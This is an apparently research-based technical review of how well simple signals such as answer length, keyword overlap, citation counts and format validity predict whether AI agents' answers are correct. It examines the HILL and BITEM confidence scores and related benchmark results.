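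Pooling 34 models could also hide a real effect. If stronger models generally write more, but each model's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, the two tendencies would cancel out. Farajiamiri and colleagues don't report length comparisons for each model, so their result rules out length as a general signal across models, but not as a signal for a particular agent.

With the evidence reports, the typical answer more than doubled in length and accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. A formula that rewards length would therefore score the more accurate condition higher, but accuracy probably improved because of the evidence, not the extra words. The formula would also have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones within that condition, because most would reach the 200 words (roughly 270 tokens) needed for full marks.

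### The length of the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A program that scores only the final answer ignores this text, but a developer with access to it can count its tokens too. Several studies have found that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning.

In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. The lengths still overlapped heavily, and *U-Space* therefore treats length as useful in aggregate but not sufficient for judging a single answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that wrong responses were longer for nearly all the models it tested. Some long responses may be wrong because they hit a length limit before reaching the answer, but this can't fully explain the pattern, which also held well below the limit.

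Such comparisons mix easy and hard questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) avoided this by comparing attempts at the same question. Two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempted each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

Problem difficulty can't explain those gaps. But a few attempts that kept repeating the same steps could account for much of the average. The result also covers only two small models doing mathematics.

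How well output length predicts correctness depends on the form of the answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested eight open models on five benchmarks and graded answers by exact match, so answer length couldn't bias the grading. On one benchmark, output length reached an AUROC of 0.965. Devic and colleagues had earlier reported 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for models without reasoning training, and attributed the difference to that training.

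Althoubi reproduced their multiple-choice results but disagrees with that explanation. For two models that could run with reasoning on or off, length was an equally good signal in both modes on open-ended mathematics, so Althoubi concludes that the answer format matters, not the training. This may partly explain the weak result in radiology, where the questions were all multiple-choice.

Althoubi tested seven ways of using confidence signals to weight votes among eight answers to the same question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

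Length can also influence scores that don't appear to count words. The negative log-probability of a whole answer is its length times the average per token, so a longer answer generally looks less certain. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between semantic entropy and length was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. For EigenScore, a method based on the models' internal states, it was 0.83 and 0.89. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines a method that discards chains with low token probabilities and concludes that much of what the method detects in the chains studied is their length.

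A model's stated confidence may already reflect the length of its reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that as reasoning chains grew longer, models became less accurate and stated lower confidence, especially the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Lowering such a model's stated confidence further for length could therefore count the same evidence twice.

Longer reasoning doesn't always go with worse answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on identifying causes and effects described in documents. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score was 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. Most of the other models also scored modestly higher with longer reasoning, though the margins of error were wide. A document can contain many causal relationships, so a model may find more of them by reasoning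 longer. In mathematics, where a problem usually has one answer, long reasoning may mean that the model has failed to find it.

Failed agent runs tended to be longer, which fits the mathematics pattern better. Hathidara's control using step number and output length is one example of this evidence. A designer who rewards longer final reports could therefore have good reason to penalize longer runs.

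### Overlap with what?

A program can compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, the question or a source document. Reference answers exist only in tests, so a composite score in live use has to rely on the question or the source. Test results for overlap with a reference therefore don't apply directly to such a score.

Researchers often measure overlap with a reference using ROUGE-L. A program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer to get precision P, and by the number in the reference to get recall R. The score is

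F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule marks an answer right if its F1 is at least 0.3. Applied to the plant question, this rule can produce odd results:

| Reference answer | Agent's answer | F1 | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1987 | 1.00 | right |
| 1987 | The first plant opened in 1987 | 0.29 | wrong |
| The plant opened in 1987 | The plant opened in 1978 | 0.80 | right |

With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the question sets they examined had only one or two words.

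*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE and the model judge with human judgment on 200 of Mistral's answers, each labelled by three people. People agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 73.6% of the model judge's. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but the results table shows that it is low.

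The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the model judge disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary answers. On all three question sets, ROUGE scores distinguished fairly well between answers the judge marked right and those it marked wrong, with AUROCs of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral.

ROUGE's bias against long answers can make a confidence signal look better than it is. Perplexity detected Mistral's wrong answers on NQ-Open with an AUROC of 0.852 using labels from ROUGE, but only 0.584 using labels from the model judge. This is a drop of 31%; the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower number. In another test, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers raised the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no information.

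### Keywords in a live score

Keyword overlap with the question can show that an answer is on topic, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right. If the question is "When did the company's first plant open?", the overlap is the same whichever year the agent gives.

Overlap with a source is more useful, because an answer that shares no words with the documents may well be invented. But it can miss small changes that reverse the meaning. If a source reads "The plant was closed during the strike", a keyword check that drops common words keeps only "plant", "closed" and "strike". Many lists of common words include "not", "before" and "during", so the check can miss an added "not" or a change from "during" to "before". The table also gives the cosine similarity of the full word counts, which is the measure rag-guard uses.

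| Answer | Keywords shared | Cosine similarity | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant was not closed during the strike. | 3 of 3 | 0.95 | No, it says the opposite |
| The plant was closed before the strike. | 3 of 3 | 0.89 | No |
| Production halted while workers walked out. | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | Yes, in other words |

Both measures score the two unsupported answers higher than the good paraphrase. The example is constructed, and agents that copy phrases from their sources may usually copy the meaning too. *The Illusion of Progress*, Ielanskyi and colleagues, and Santilli and colleagues all tested overlap with reference answers, not with questions or retrieved documents, so their results don't show how well this feature works in a live score.

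A further weakness is that adding words to an answer can raise the keyword term in S but never lower it, so a long answer tends to gain from both its length and the keywords it happens to include. Santilli and colleagues point out a similar weakness in recall-only ROUGE, where a model can score well by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one, such as "1985, 1986 or 1987".

### Overlap compared with entailment checks

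An entailment check should handle the strike example better because it tests for support rather than shared words. *The Illusion of Progress* cites Honovich and colleagues (2022) for the finding that overlap measures can't reliably assess factual consistency. It also cites Kang and colleagues (2024), who found overlap unreliable compared with entailment methods on text in several languages.

Newer results are more mixed. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested SummaC, a tool that uses entailment to find inconsistencies in summaries. SummaC matched the model judge's labels less well than ROUGE did, possibly because the reference answers are short. Its AUROC was 0.782 for Llama's answers and 0.778 for Mistral's. Word matching only has to find the right name in the answer, while an entailment model has to compare the answer with a single word instead of a full statement.

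AlignScore, a small model trained on entailment and related tasks such as fact verification and paraphrasing, did much better in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. It was one of the language-model judges that agreed best with people, and its scores didn't depend on the length of the answer. But when Ielanskyi and colleagues used AlignScore to label answers, it ranked the uncertainty methods differently from every other labelling method. They used its default settings and think adjusting them might help.

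A developer therefore can't assume that an entailment tool will beat word overlap. The fairest comparison for an agent would use full claims and the passages they cite, because an entailment check would receive these in practice. It should include claims with a changed date or an added "not", since word overlap is most likely to miss those errors.

### Which sign to give the weights

For short factual answers, the evidence supports a negative weight on length, though the length of a single answer gives an AUROC of nearly 0.7 at best. For long answers written from evidence, zero is a better starting weight. A positive weight may suit tasks where an answer has to cover many items, but the evidence is thin and concerns the length of the reasoning rather than the answer.

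A small positive weight for shared keywords is reasonable as a check that the answer is on topic. Nothing here justifies treating three matching keywords as stronger evidence that the answer is correct than two.

A developer can find the right sign for a feature's weight for a particular agent with a modest number of correctness labels. With 200 labelled answers, 70% of them right, an uninformative feature will usually have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59. That many labels is enough to detect an effect as large as the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, but not one as small as the difference in the radiology study. The labels should come from people, tests or exact matching, to avoid a grader with its own length bias.

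Researchers could test whether length reflects more than difficulty by comparing current agents' repeated attempts at the same task, as *ShorterBetter* did for mathematics. They should measure the length of the final answer and the length of the reasoning separately. The same runs could show whether shared keywords go with correct answers, if researchers also recorded how much each answer overlaps with the question and with the documents the agent retrieved.

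## Do references and correct format go with correct answers?

References and valid format make up the other half of the weight in the constructed formula S. They seem more promising than length and keywords, because a careful agent can name its sources and a failed run often leaves malformed output. How informative either feature is depends largely on what the program checks.

### Four tests of a reference

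Suppose an agent answers the plant question with "1987" and a link. A program can apply four tests to that link, from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

| Test | What it takes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has a reference | Counting links in the text | The link is invented |
| The reference exists | A web request, or a search in an index | The page is about something else |
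| The reference is relevant | Downloading the page and comparing its subject with the claim | The page covers the plant but gives another year |
| The reference supports the claim | A model or a person reading the page against the claim | The page itself is wrong |

Most of the composites described earlier do little more than apply the first test. *HILL* also checks for a working link, and TrustifAI goes furthest by checking entailment.

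*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a link checker that does the second test in only 83 lines of code. It sends a short request to each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. A missing page with no archived copy probably never existed.

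The fourth test takes much more work than the earlier ones. One research agent in the same study gave an average of 113 links per question. A program can count those in one pass over the text, but checking whether each one supports its claim takes 113 downloads and at least as many readings by a model.

### What citation audits found

Early chatbots often made up their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a test by Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. It reports that GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%.

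Systems that search the web invent fewer references than systems that don't. Rao and colleagues checked the links that ten web-searching systems gave when answering research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't open, and between 3% and 13% neither opened nor had an archived copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

A link that opens may still not support the claim. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements made by four generative search engines. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured existence, relevance and support separately. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, then had a program pair each claim with its citation and download the cited page. A language model judged relevance and support. These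 are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of the five models, but fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. The support figures may be somewhat low. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it. Newer models have replaced all five, and their rates may be better.

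*ReportBench* (2025) describes a source that fails only the last test. OpenAI's Deep Research cited a real paper on training models to write database queries but credited it to "Kulkarni", and none of the paper's authors has that name.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports how well cited sources supported systems' answers to 17 complex questions. TREC is a long-standing series of evaluations of search systems. Human assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, read the first source cited in each sentence and gave 1 if it fully supported the sentence, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. Average scores for the competing systems ranged from about 0.03 to 0.84.

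The system with the highest support score was the least complete of the 20 that people graded on completeness, fully covering only 6% of the essential points. The most complete system covered 39% and scored 0.36 for support. A system can score well on support by saying little and staying close to its sources, so a high support score doesn't mean the answer is good.

A language model can do the assessors' work, though less accurately. In the same test, the open model GPT-OSS 120B ranked the systems much as people did but gave higher scores. It gave the best-supported system 0.95, compared with 0.84 from people, and the most complete system 0.50, compared with 0.36. A developer who relies on such a judge should therefore expect its support rates to be too high.

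A cited document can fully support an answer that is wrong. In the plant example with two conflicting documents, suppose the annual report's 1987 is right and the company history's 1989 is wrong. Then an answer of "1989" that cites the company history passes all four tests despite being wrong, while the correct answer, "1987", fails the first test if it has no reference.

### More references

S increases with each reference up to the third, which assumes that answers with more references are right more often. Onweller and colleagues found that OpenAI's models cited the most, but the cited pages supported 39% to 59% of their claims, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's models. The researchers suggest that a model mixes up sources more easily when it has many to combine.

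Comparisons between models can't settle this, because models differ in much more than how often they cite. Rao and colleagues' results are also more mixed than their conclusion that the relationship is "if anything, inverse". On one set of expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, yet a slightly higher share of Claude's links were dead (9.4% against 8.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 links per question and had the lowest share of dead ones (4.2%). On another set, OpenAI's research agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% of them appeared to be invented, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models that cited far less.

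Citation density doesn't clearly separate good systems from bad ones either. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports that its system for writing literature surveys has better citation reliability than two rivals. The system produced 0.29 citations per sentence, between the rivals' 0.25 and 0.31. Three systems are too few to show a trend.

Onweller and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, keeping the model fixed while varying the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the share of relevant pages stayed above 92%. An agent limited to two calls can't cite many pages, so the starting figures may rest on small counts. But GPT-5.4's share of supported claims had already fallen to 46% at ten calls, and it was below that at every higher limit.

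These studies measure citation quality, not whether the final answer is right. To justify the weight in S, a developer would have to check whether an agent's answers to similar questions are right more often when they have three references than when they have one. None of these studies made that comparison.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were randomly chosen than when they were valid.

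### Valid format and right values

A format check can catch output that stops halfway, a missing field or an error message where a tool's result should be. These failures still happen with large documents. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, had six leading models of the time fill in structured records from 35 PDF files. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid records. The other 103 failed for these reasons:

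| Reason | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No output | 41 |
| A stray comma before a closing bracket | 31 |
| The provider rejected the PDF as too long | 20 |
| The output stopped partway | 9 |
| The input exceeded the model's limit | 2 |

A format check would catch all of these, but not a wrong value in a valid field. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years". A model entered "25 to 35", which has the right type and is in the right field.

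They tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, from scanned pages converted to text, and from meeting transcripts. They measured validity separately from accuracy:

| Material and model | Valid records | Values right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Text, GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Text, GPT-OSS 20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |
| Scanned pages, Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
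| Meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |
| Meetings, Qwen3 30B | 99.1% | 19.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 produced almost no invalid records from text, but more than half of its records contained at least one error. On meetings, Qwen3 produced valid records more often than Gemini but correct ones less often.

The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer said "American", and a correct list in the wrong order also counted as wrong. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on text rises from 82.5% to 88.7%. The company that built the benchmark also ranks its own model, though not first. Neither point affects the main result, since the gap between validity and accuracy is large for every model.

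Ferguson and colleagues found a similar gap. In the valid records, 72.9% of fields were right, and those records came mostly from the easier documents. On sports results, 90% of attempts were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Strict scoring accounts for part of that gap, because one discrepancy in a nested list of athletes could fail the whole list.

### Checks that nearly every answer passes

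A check can separate right answers from wrong ones only if they pass at different rates. Suppose a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong answers pass. Used alone as a score, the check has

AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

If every answer passes, a and b are both 1 and the AUROC is 0.50.

If a record counts as right only when every value is right, Singh and colleagues' results are enough to calculate how well a format check separates right records from wrong ones. All of GPT-5.4's right records from text passed the check. So did about 99.94% of its wrong ones, because only 0.03% of all its records failed. The AUROC is therefore 0.5003, which makes the check useless for ranking GPT-5.4's answers. For GPT-OSS 20B, about 77% of the wrong records passed, and the AUROC is 0.61. The check is more informative when a model often breaks the format.

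If every answer has a valid format, the format term in S adds 0.20 to every score without changing the ranking. An answer then needs only 0.60 from the other three features to reach a cut-off of 0.80. Only those three features distinguish between answers, though the designer may think all four do.

A score that rewards working links also loses most of its ability to tell one answer from another once models can check and replace their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models their link checker as a tool, so that the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps readers, but it leaves few broken links for the score to detect.

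### Forcing the format

Many providers can force a model to produce output in a required format. At each step, a program blocks every token that would break the format, and the model generates one of the rest. Researchers call this constrained decoding and disagree about whether it makes answers less accurate.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that forcing a model's output into a valid format can't lower its chance of giving the right answer, provided that the right answer fits the format and the reasoning before it stays the same. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a right answer in valid form, a 30% chance of a wrong answer in valid form and a 10% chance of unreadable output. Blocking the unreadable output and rescaling the rest raises the chance of a right answer to 60/90, or 67%. In the paper's tests of eleven open models, forced output matched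 or beat unforced output when the prompt and the expected format were the same.

Other tests found that requiring a format lowered accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparison on 200 school-level maths problems, with the models' separate reasoning mode turned off. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy little or not at all, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on one open model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on a third. *The Format Tax* (2026) also found losses in most open models, but attributes them mainly to the request in the prompt rather than to enforcing the format by blocking tokens.

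Whether the model can reason before it fills in the record probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini got only 10% of hard maths problems right when it had to answer through a function call, because it wrote the call without reasoning first. A looser mode that required only valid JSON lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, which could be chance. *The Format Tax* found that reasoning freely first recovers most of the lost accuracy, and that recent closed models lose almost none. Requiring a simple format is therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy much for a current agent that reasons before it answers.

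For complicated formats, however, the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37% when Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with the providers' own enforcement modes. All three providers rejected the format for résumés. On credit agreements, GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 87% to 70%, though that result comes from only ten documents.

Validity can rise while accuracy falls, which is a risk for a confidence score. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on 995 messages and found that prompts which secured valid structure in weaker models also led to more wrong values. Such a prompt would raise S even though more of the values were wrong.

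### What a failed check is worth

Defenders of these checks can reply that a failure may be strong evidence of an error, even if a pass is weak evidence that the answer is right. A constructed example with 1,000 answers shows how both can be true:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 690 | 260 | 950 | 73% |
| Fails the check | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

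Passing the check raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 73%, while failing lowers it to 20%. The check's AUROC is only 0.56 because 260 of the 300 wrong answers pass. Still, a reviewer with time for 50 answers would do well to start with the ones that failed.

The asymmetry arises because few answers fail. Even if all 50 failures were wrong, the 950 passes would include all 700 right answers, so only 74% of the passes would be right. Passing a check that 95% of answers pass can never raise confidence much. In this example, a better rule than the flat bonus in S would start near the base rate, add almost nothing for a pass and subtract about half for a failure.

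A failed check means more when the check rarely raises false alarms, and false-alarm rates vary widely among real checks. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 331,809 citations written by language models and found about half of them invalid. People examined 400 of the citations that failed and found 392 invalid. All 400 in a sample of citations that passed were valid.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, obtained very different results for Ukrainian law. The check looked up each cited statute in an index compiled from court decisions. With a small index, it flagged 15% to 21% of the citations in 400 answers. With a much larger one, it flagged 0.1% to 1.1% of the same citations. All 54 provisions flagged with the small index were real, and only two of the four flagged with the larger index were clearly invented. A failed lookup in a small index is therefore poor evidence that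 the answer is wrong.

Link and format checks also raise false alarms. Rao and colleagues' tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to live pages or to sites that were blocking the tool. The stray commas in Ferguson and colleagues' test stop a strict program from reading a record, but the record's values may be correct.

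An existence check that relies on an index such as Google Scholar could also accept an invented reference because somebody had cited it before. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a steep rise since 2024 in references that already appear in Google Scholar but match no real publication.

None of these results shows whether an agent's answers are right more often when their references are real or their format is valid. The citation studies checked references, but an answer can be right even if its reference is invented. The extraction benchmarks automatically count an invalid record as wrong, so they can't show how often the contents of invalid records are right.

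A developer could fill in the table by saving an agent's first drafts, before any automatic retry, and recording which checks each one fails. People would then grade the drafts on content alone. If 5% of drafts fail, 1,000 runs yield about 50 failures. Grading those 50 and a random 200 of the passes takes 250 labels instead of 1,000. If 20% of the failures were correct, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is narrow enough to tell whether a failed check is a useful warning or a false alarm.

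## Two hand-built scores tested on questions with known answers

Length, links and valid format are weak signals individually. A sum of weak signals can still work well if each term catches errors that the others miss, but finding out whether it does requires testing the whole formula. *HILL* and a 2026 system called BITEM both have a published scoring rule and a published test of it.

### Five terms and 128 questions

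*HILL* dates from the early years of chatbots. Its designers built it on ChatGPT 3.5, so its error rates reveal little about current models.

The tool passes the user's question to ChatGPT and then sends the same model four more requests about the answer. It asks for web addresses that support the answer, for ratings of its political leaning and commercial interest, for a list of factual errors and subjective statements, and for an accuracy score from 0 to 100. A program opens each web address and drops any that don't work, which removed about half of them in early trials. The confidence score is

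C = 0.1S + 0.5A + 0.05P + 0.05M + 0.3T

A is the model's assessment of its own answer, divided by 100. P and M are the political and monetary ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. S is 0 if no link works and 0.5 if one does, and each additional working link adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. T starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for each flagged error, reaching 0 at four errors.

Suppose an answer has three working links, a self-assessment of 90 and one flagged error, and that both ratings are at their best value:

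| Term | Value | Weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (S) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| Self-assessment (A) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| Political leaning (P) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Monetary interest (M) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Absence of flagged errors (T) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| **Score C** | | | **0.845** |

With no links and no flagged error, the same answer would score 0.850, so three working links add slightly less than one flagged error subtracts. Even the first link adds only 0.05, as much as ten points of self-assessment, although the designers intended links to give a considerable boost.

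ChatGPT's judgments of its own answer carry 90% of the weight. ChatGPT also supplies the links, but only after it has written the answer, so a link doesn't show where the answer came from. One user the designers interviewed assumed the information had been taken from the Wikipedia page listed as a source.

The political and monetary terms measure whether an answer is slanted or paid for, which has little to do with whether it is true. They came from earlier work on what users want to see. When nine people tried prototypes, they rated the warning about monetary interest highest among the disclosures and the political indicator lowest, yet the two terms have the same weight in the score. For a question about prime numbers, both terms should be close to their maximum, which adds about 0.10 to the score of any answer, right or wrong.

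The designers tested the scores on 128 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about short texts. Half were answerable. The other half contained a hidden negation or a false assumption. One of these was about who included 1 as the first prime number in the mid-20th century. The designers checked the replies by hand, accepting an admission of not knowing where appropriate, and counted 90 as right and 38 as wrong.

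The right answers had a mean score of 83.80 and the wrong ones 82.44. This is the most important finding about the score, although the designers wrote that the analysis "yielded no interesting results". A gap of 1.36 points on a 100-point scale makes a useful cut-off unlikely. The scores were also about 13 points too high on average, since 70% of the answers were right. The paper gives no AUROC, and two means aren't enough to calculate one.

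One part of the formula, ChatGPT's error flag, did better than the total score. ChatGPT flagged errors in 24 of the 38 wrong answers and 28 of the 90 right ones. About 46% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 18% of the others. Used alone, the flag has an AUROC of 0.66.

The flags can also explain the whole gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers. Flagged answers scored 4.65 points lower than unflagged ones, and wrong answers were flagged 32 percentage points more often than right ones. Multiplying these figures gives a gap of about 1.5 points, slightly more than the actual 1.36. The self-assessment, which made up half of the total weight, apparently did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

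It may even have offset some of the flags' effect. ChatGPT raised 73 flags on 52 answers, which by the formula should have lowered those answers' scores by 10.5 points on average instead of 4.65. Either the other terms were higher for flagged answers or some of the flags never entered the score. In a newer test, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found a similar weakness in self-assessment. The score that the model gave its own answer was little better than random guessing at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

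Users nevertheless liked *HILL*. Seventeen survey participants rated its validity 6.00 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.82 for plain ChatGPT. They were also less critical of factual statements from *HILL* (3.76) than from ChatGPT (5.12). But ChatGPT writes the answers in both cases, so the higher validity rating can't reflect better answers. The designers acknowledge that users may rely too much on *HILL* when it misses an error, and that participants may have given the ratings they thought the designers wanted.

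### Counting checked evidence

*HILL* uses the same model to answer and to judge the answer. BITEM, a team from two Swiss research institutions, did not let its model rate itself.

The team built its agent for R2C2 ("RAG Responses: Confident and Correct?"), a task at NTCIR-19, the latest round of a Japanese series of evaluations of search systems. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's design. Teams answer questions about films using some 550,000 documents from Wikipedia and a Star Wars encyclopedia. With each short answer, they submit a confidence score from 0 to 100 and up to ten supporting claims, each tied to a passage. The organisers wrote new questions because models might already have seen the ones in existing test sets.

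Under the grading plan, a language model first discards any claim that the cited passage doesn't support. A second model then grades the answer as right or wrong, treating the remaining claims as true, and people correct the verdicts where necessary.

*RAG Responses* (Tao, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample submission. The question is which actor starred in a film called *The Manchurian Candidate* and later played Captain America. The answer given is "Anthony Mackie", with a confidence of 90 and five claims. Two of the claims help establish the answer, and two are true but irrelevant. The fifth comes from a misread cast list and names an actor called "Harvey Janet". The answer is still right, but a formula that counted claims would give credit for all five.

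The organisers didn't prescribe a way to compute confidence. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a workshop asked whether an answer deserves a higher score when two separate sets of claims lead to it instead of one. An organiser replied that this was for the teams to explore.

BITEM chose to reward the amount of evidence, provided that it had passed a check. Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, describe how this works:

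1. The model searches, reads passages and records claims, each with a quotation from a passage.
2. A program outside the model confirms that the quotation appears in the passage. Two entailment models then test whether it supports the claim.
3. When the model submits an answer, the program counts the distinct passages behind the verified claims. It normally requires two, though one passage with very strong support is enough.
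4. The program computes the confidence from those passages and gives each claim more weight the more of the answer's words it contains. If the result is below a set minimum, the program sends the model back to work.

This treats evidence far more strictly than counting links does, but the entailment models compare each claim only with its passage. Word overlap alone connects the claim to the answer, and a wrong year barely lowers that overlap. A verified claim that the plant opened in 1987 would therefore add to the confidence in an answer of 1978.

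The agent attempted each question three or four times. Before each new attempt, the program removed the passages the agent had already seen from the search collection. The team submitted three ways of turning these attempts into an answer and a score. One used only the first attempt, one took the answer with the highest confidence, and one added up the confidence for each distinct answer, capped at 100.

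### The harmonic mean of rewards

R2C2 ranks confidence scores by the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR), which Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, proposed. It has two components:

R_U = mean confidence on right answers

R_O = 1 − mean confidence on wrong answers

HMR = 2 · R_U · R_O / (R_U + R_O)

All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two components, so a system can't make up for high confidence on its wrong answers with high confidence on its right ones. With components of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the HMR is 0.18.

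Sakai objects that ECE can improve when a confidence score gets worse. In one of his examples, a bin contains three answers scored 0.4, of which two are right, so the average score is 0.27 below the accuracy. If the system raises its confidence in the wrong answer to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.20 and ECE falls, which counts as an improvement. HMR also falls, but a lower HMR is a worse result.

Sakai makes the same objection to the Brier score, but his counterexample uses a version that adds up errors over every option in a multiple-choice question. The simpler version, with one score and one label per answer, doesn't have this problem because its penalty always grows when confidence rises on a wrong answer or falls on a right one. Sakai tested HMR only on small invented examples and doesn't suggest replacing calibration measures with it everywhere.

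### More confident when wrong

BITEM's answers were good. The best of its three official runs got 59 of 64 questions right and came sixth out of 25 on accuracy, but only 13th on HMR. The table also includes a run that the team reconstructed after the contest, in which the model picked an answer from all the passes and stated its own confidence:

| Run | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | HMR |
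|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 58 of 64 | 0.810 | 0.837 | 0.2719 |
| Most confident submission | 59 of 64 | 0.848 | 0.654 | 0.4915 |
| Summed agreement | 57 of 64 | 0.990 | 0.753 | 0.3956 |
| Stated by the model | 60 of 64 | 0.943 | 0.825 | 0.2952 |

On a single pass, the score was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and its AUROC was 0.463. Of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50, 12 were right, so a reviewer who checked them would have found about as many errors as in 13 answers picked at random.

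The model's stated confidence was 12 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it still averaged above 0.80 for wrong answers. The comparison with the single pass isn't entirely fair, because the model could see the results of every pass when it chose its answer.

Knafou and colleagues conclude that their score measured how much the agent had read, not how well the evidence supported the answer. The agent's instructions may have made this worse by telling it to submit as soon as two claims support an answer. It can therefore finish an easy question after one search, with little evidence recorded, but may keep searching on a hard question and collect more verified passages. If so, harder questions would tend to get higher scores, which could explain why right answers didn't score higher than wrong ones.

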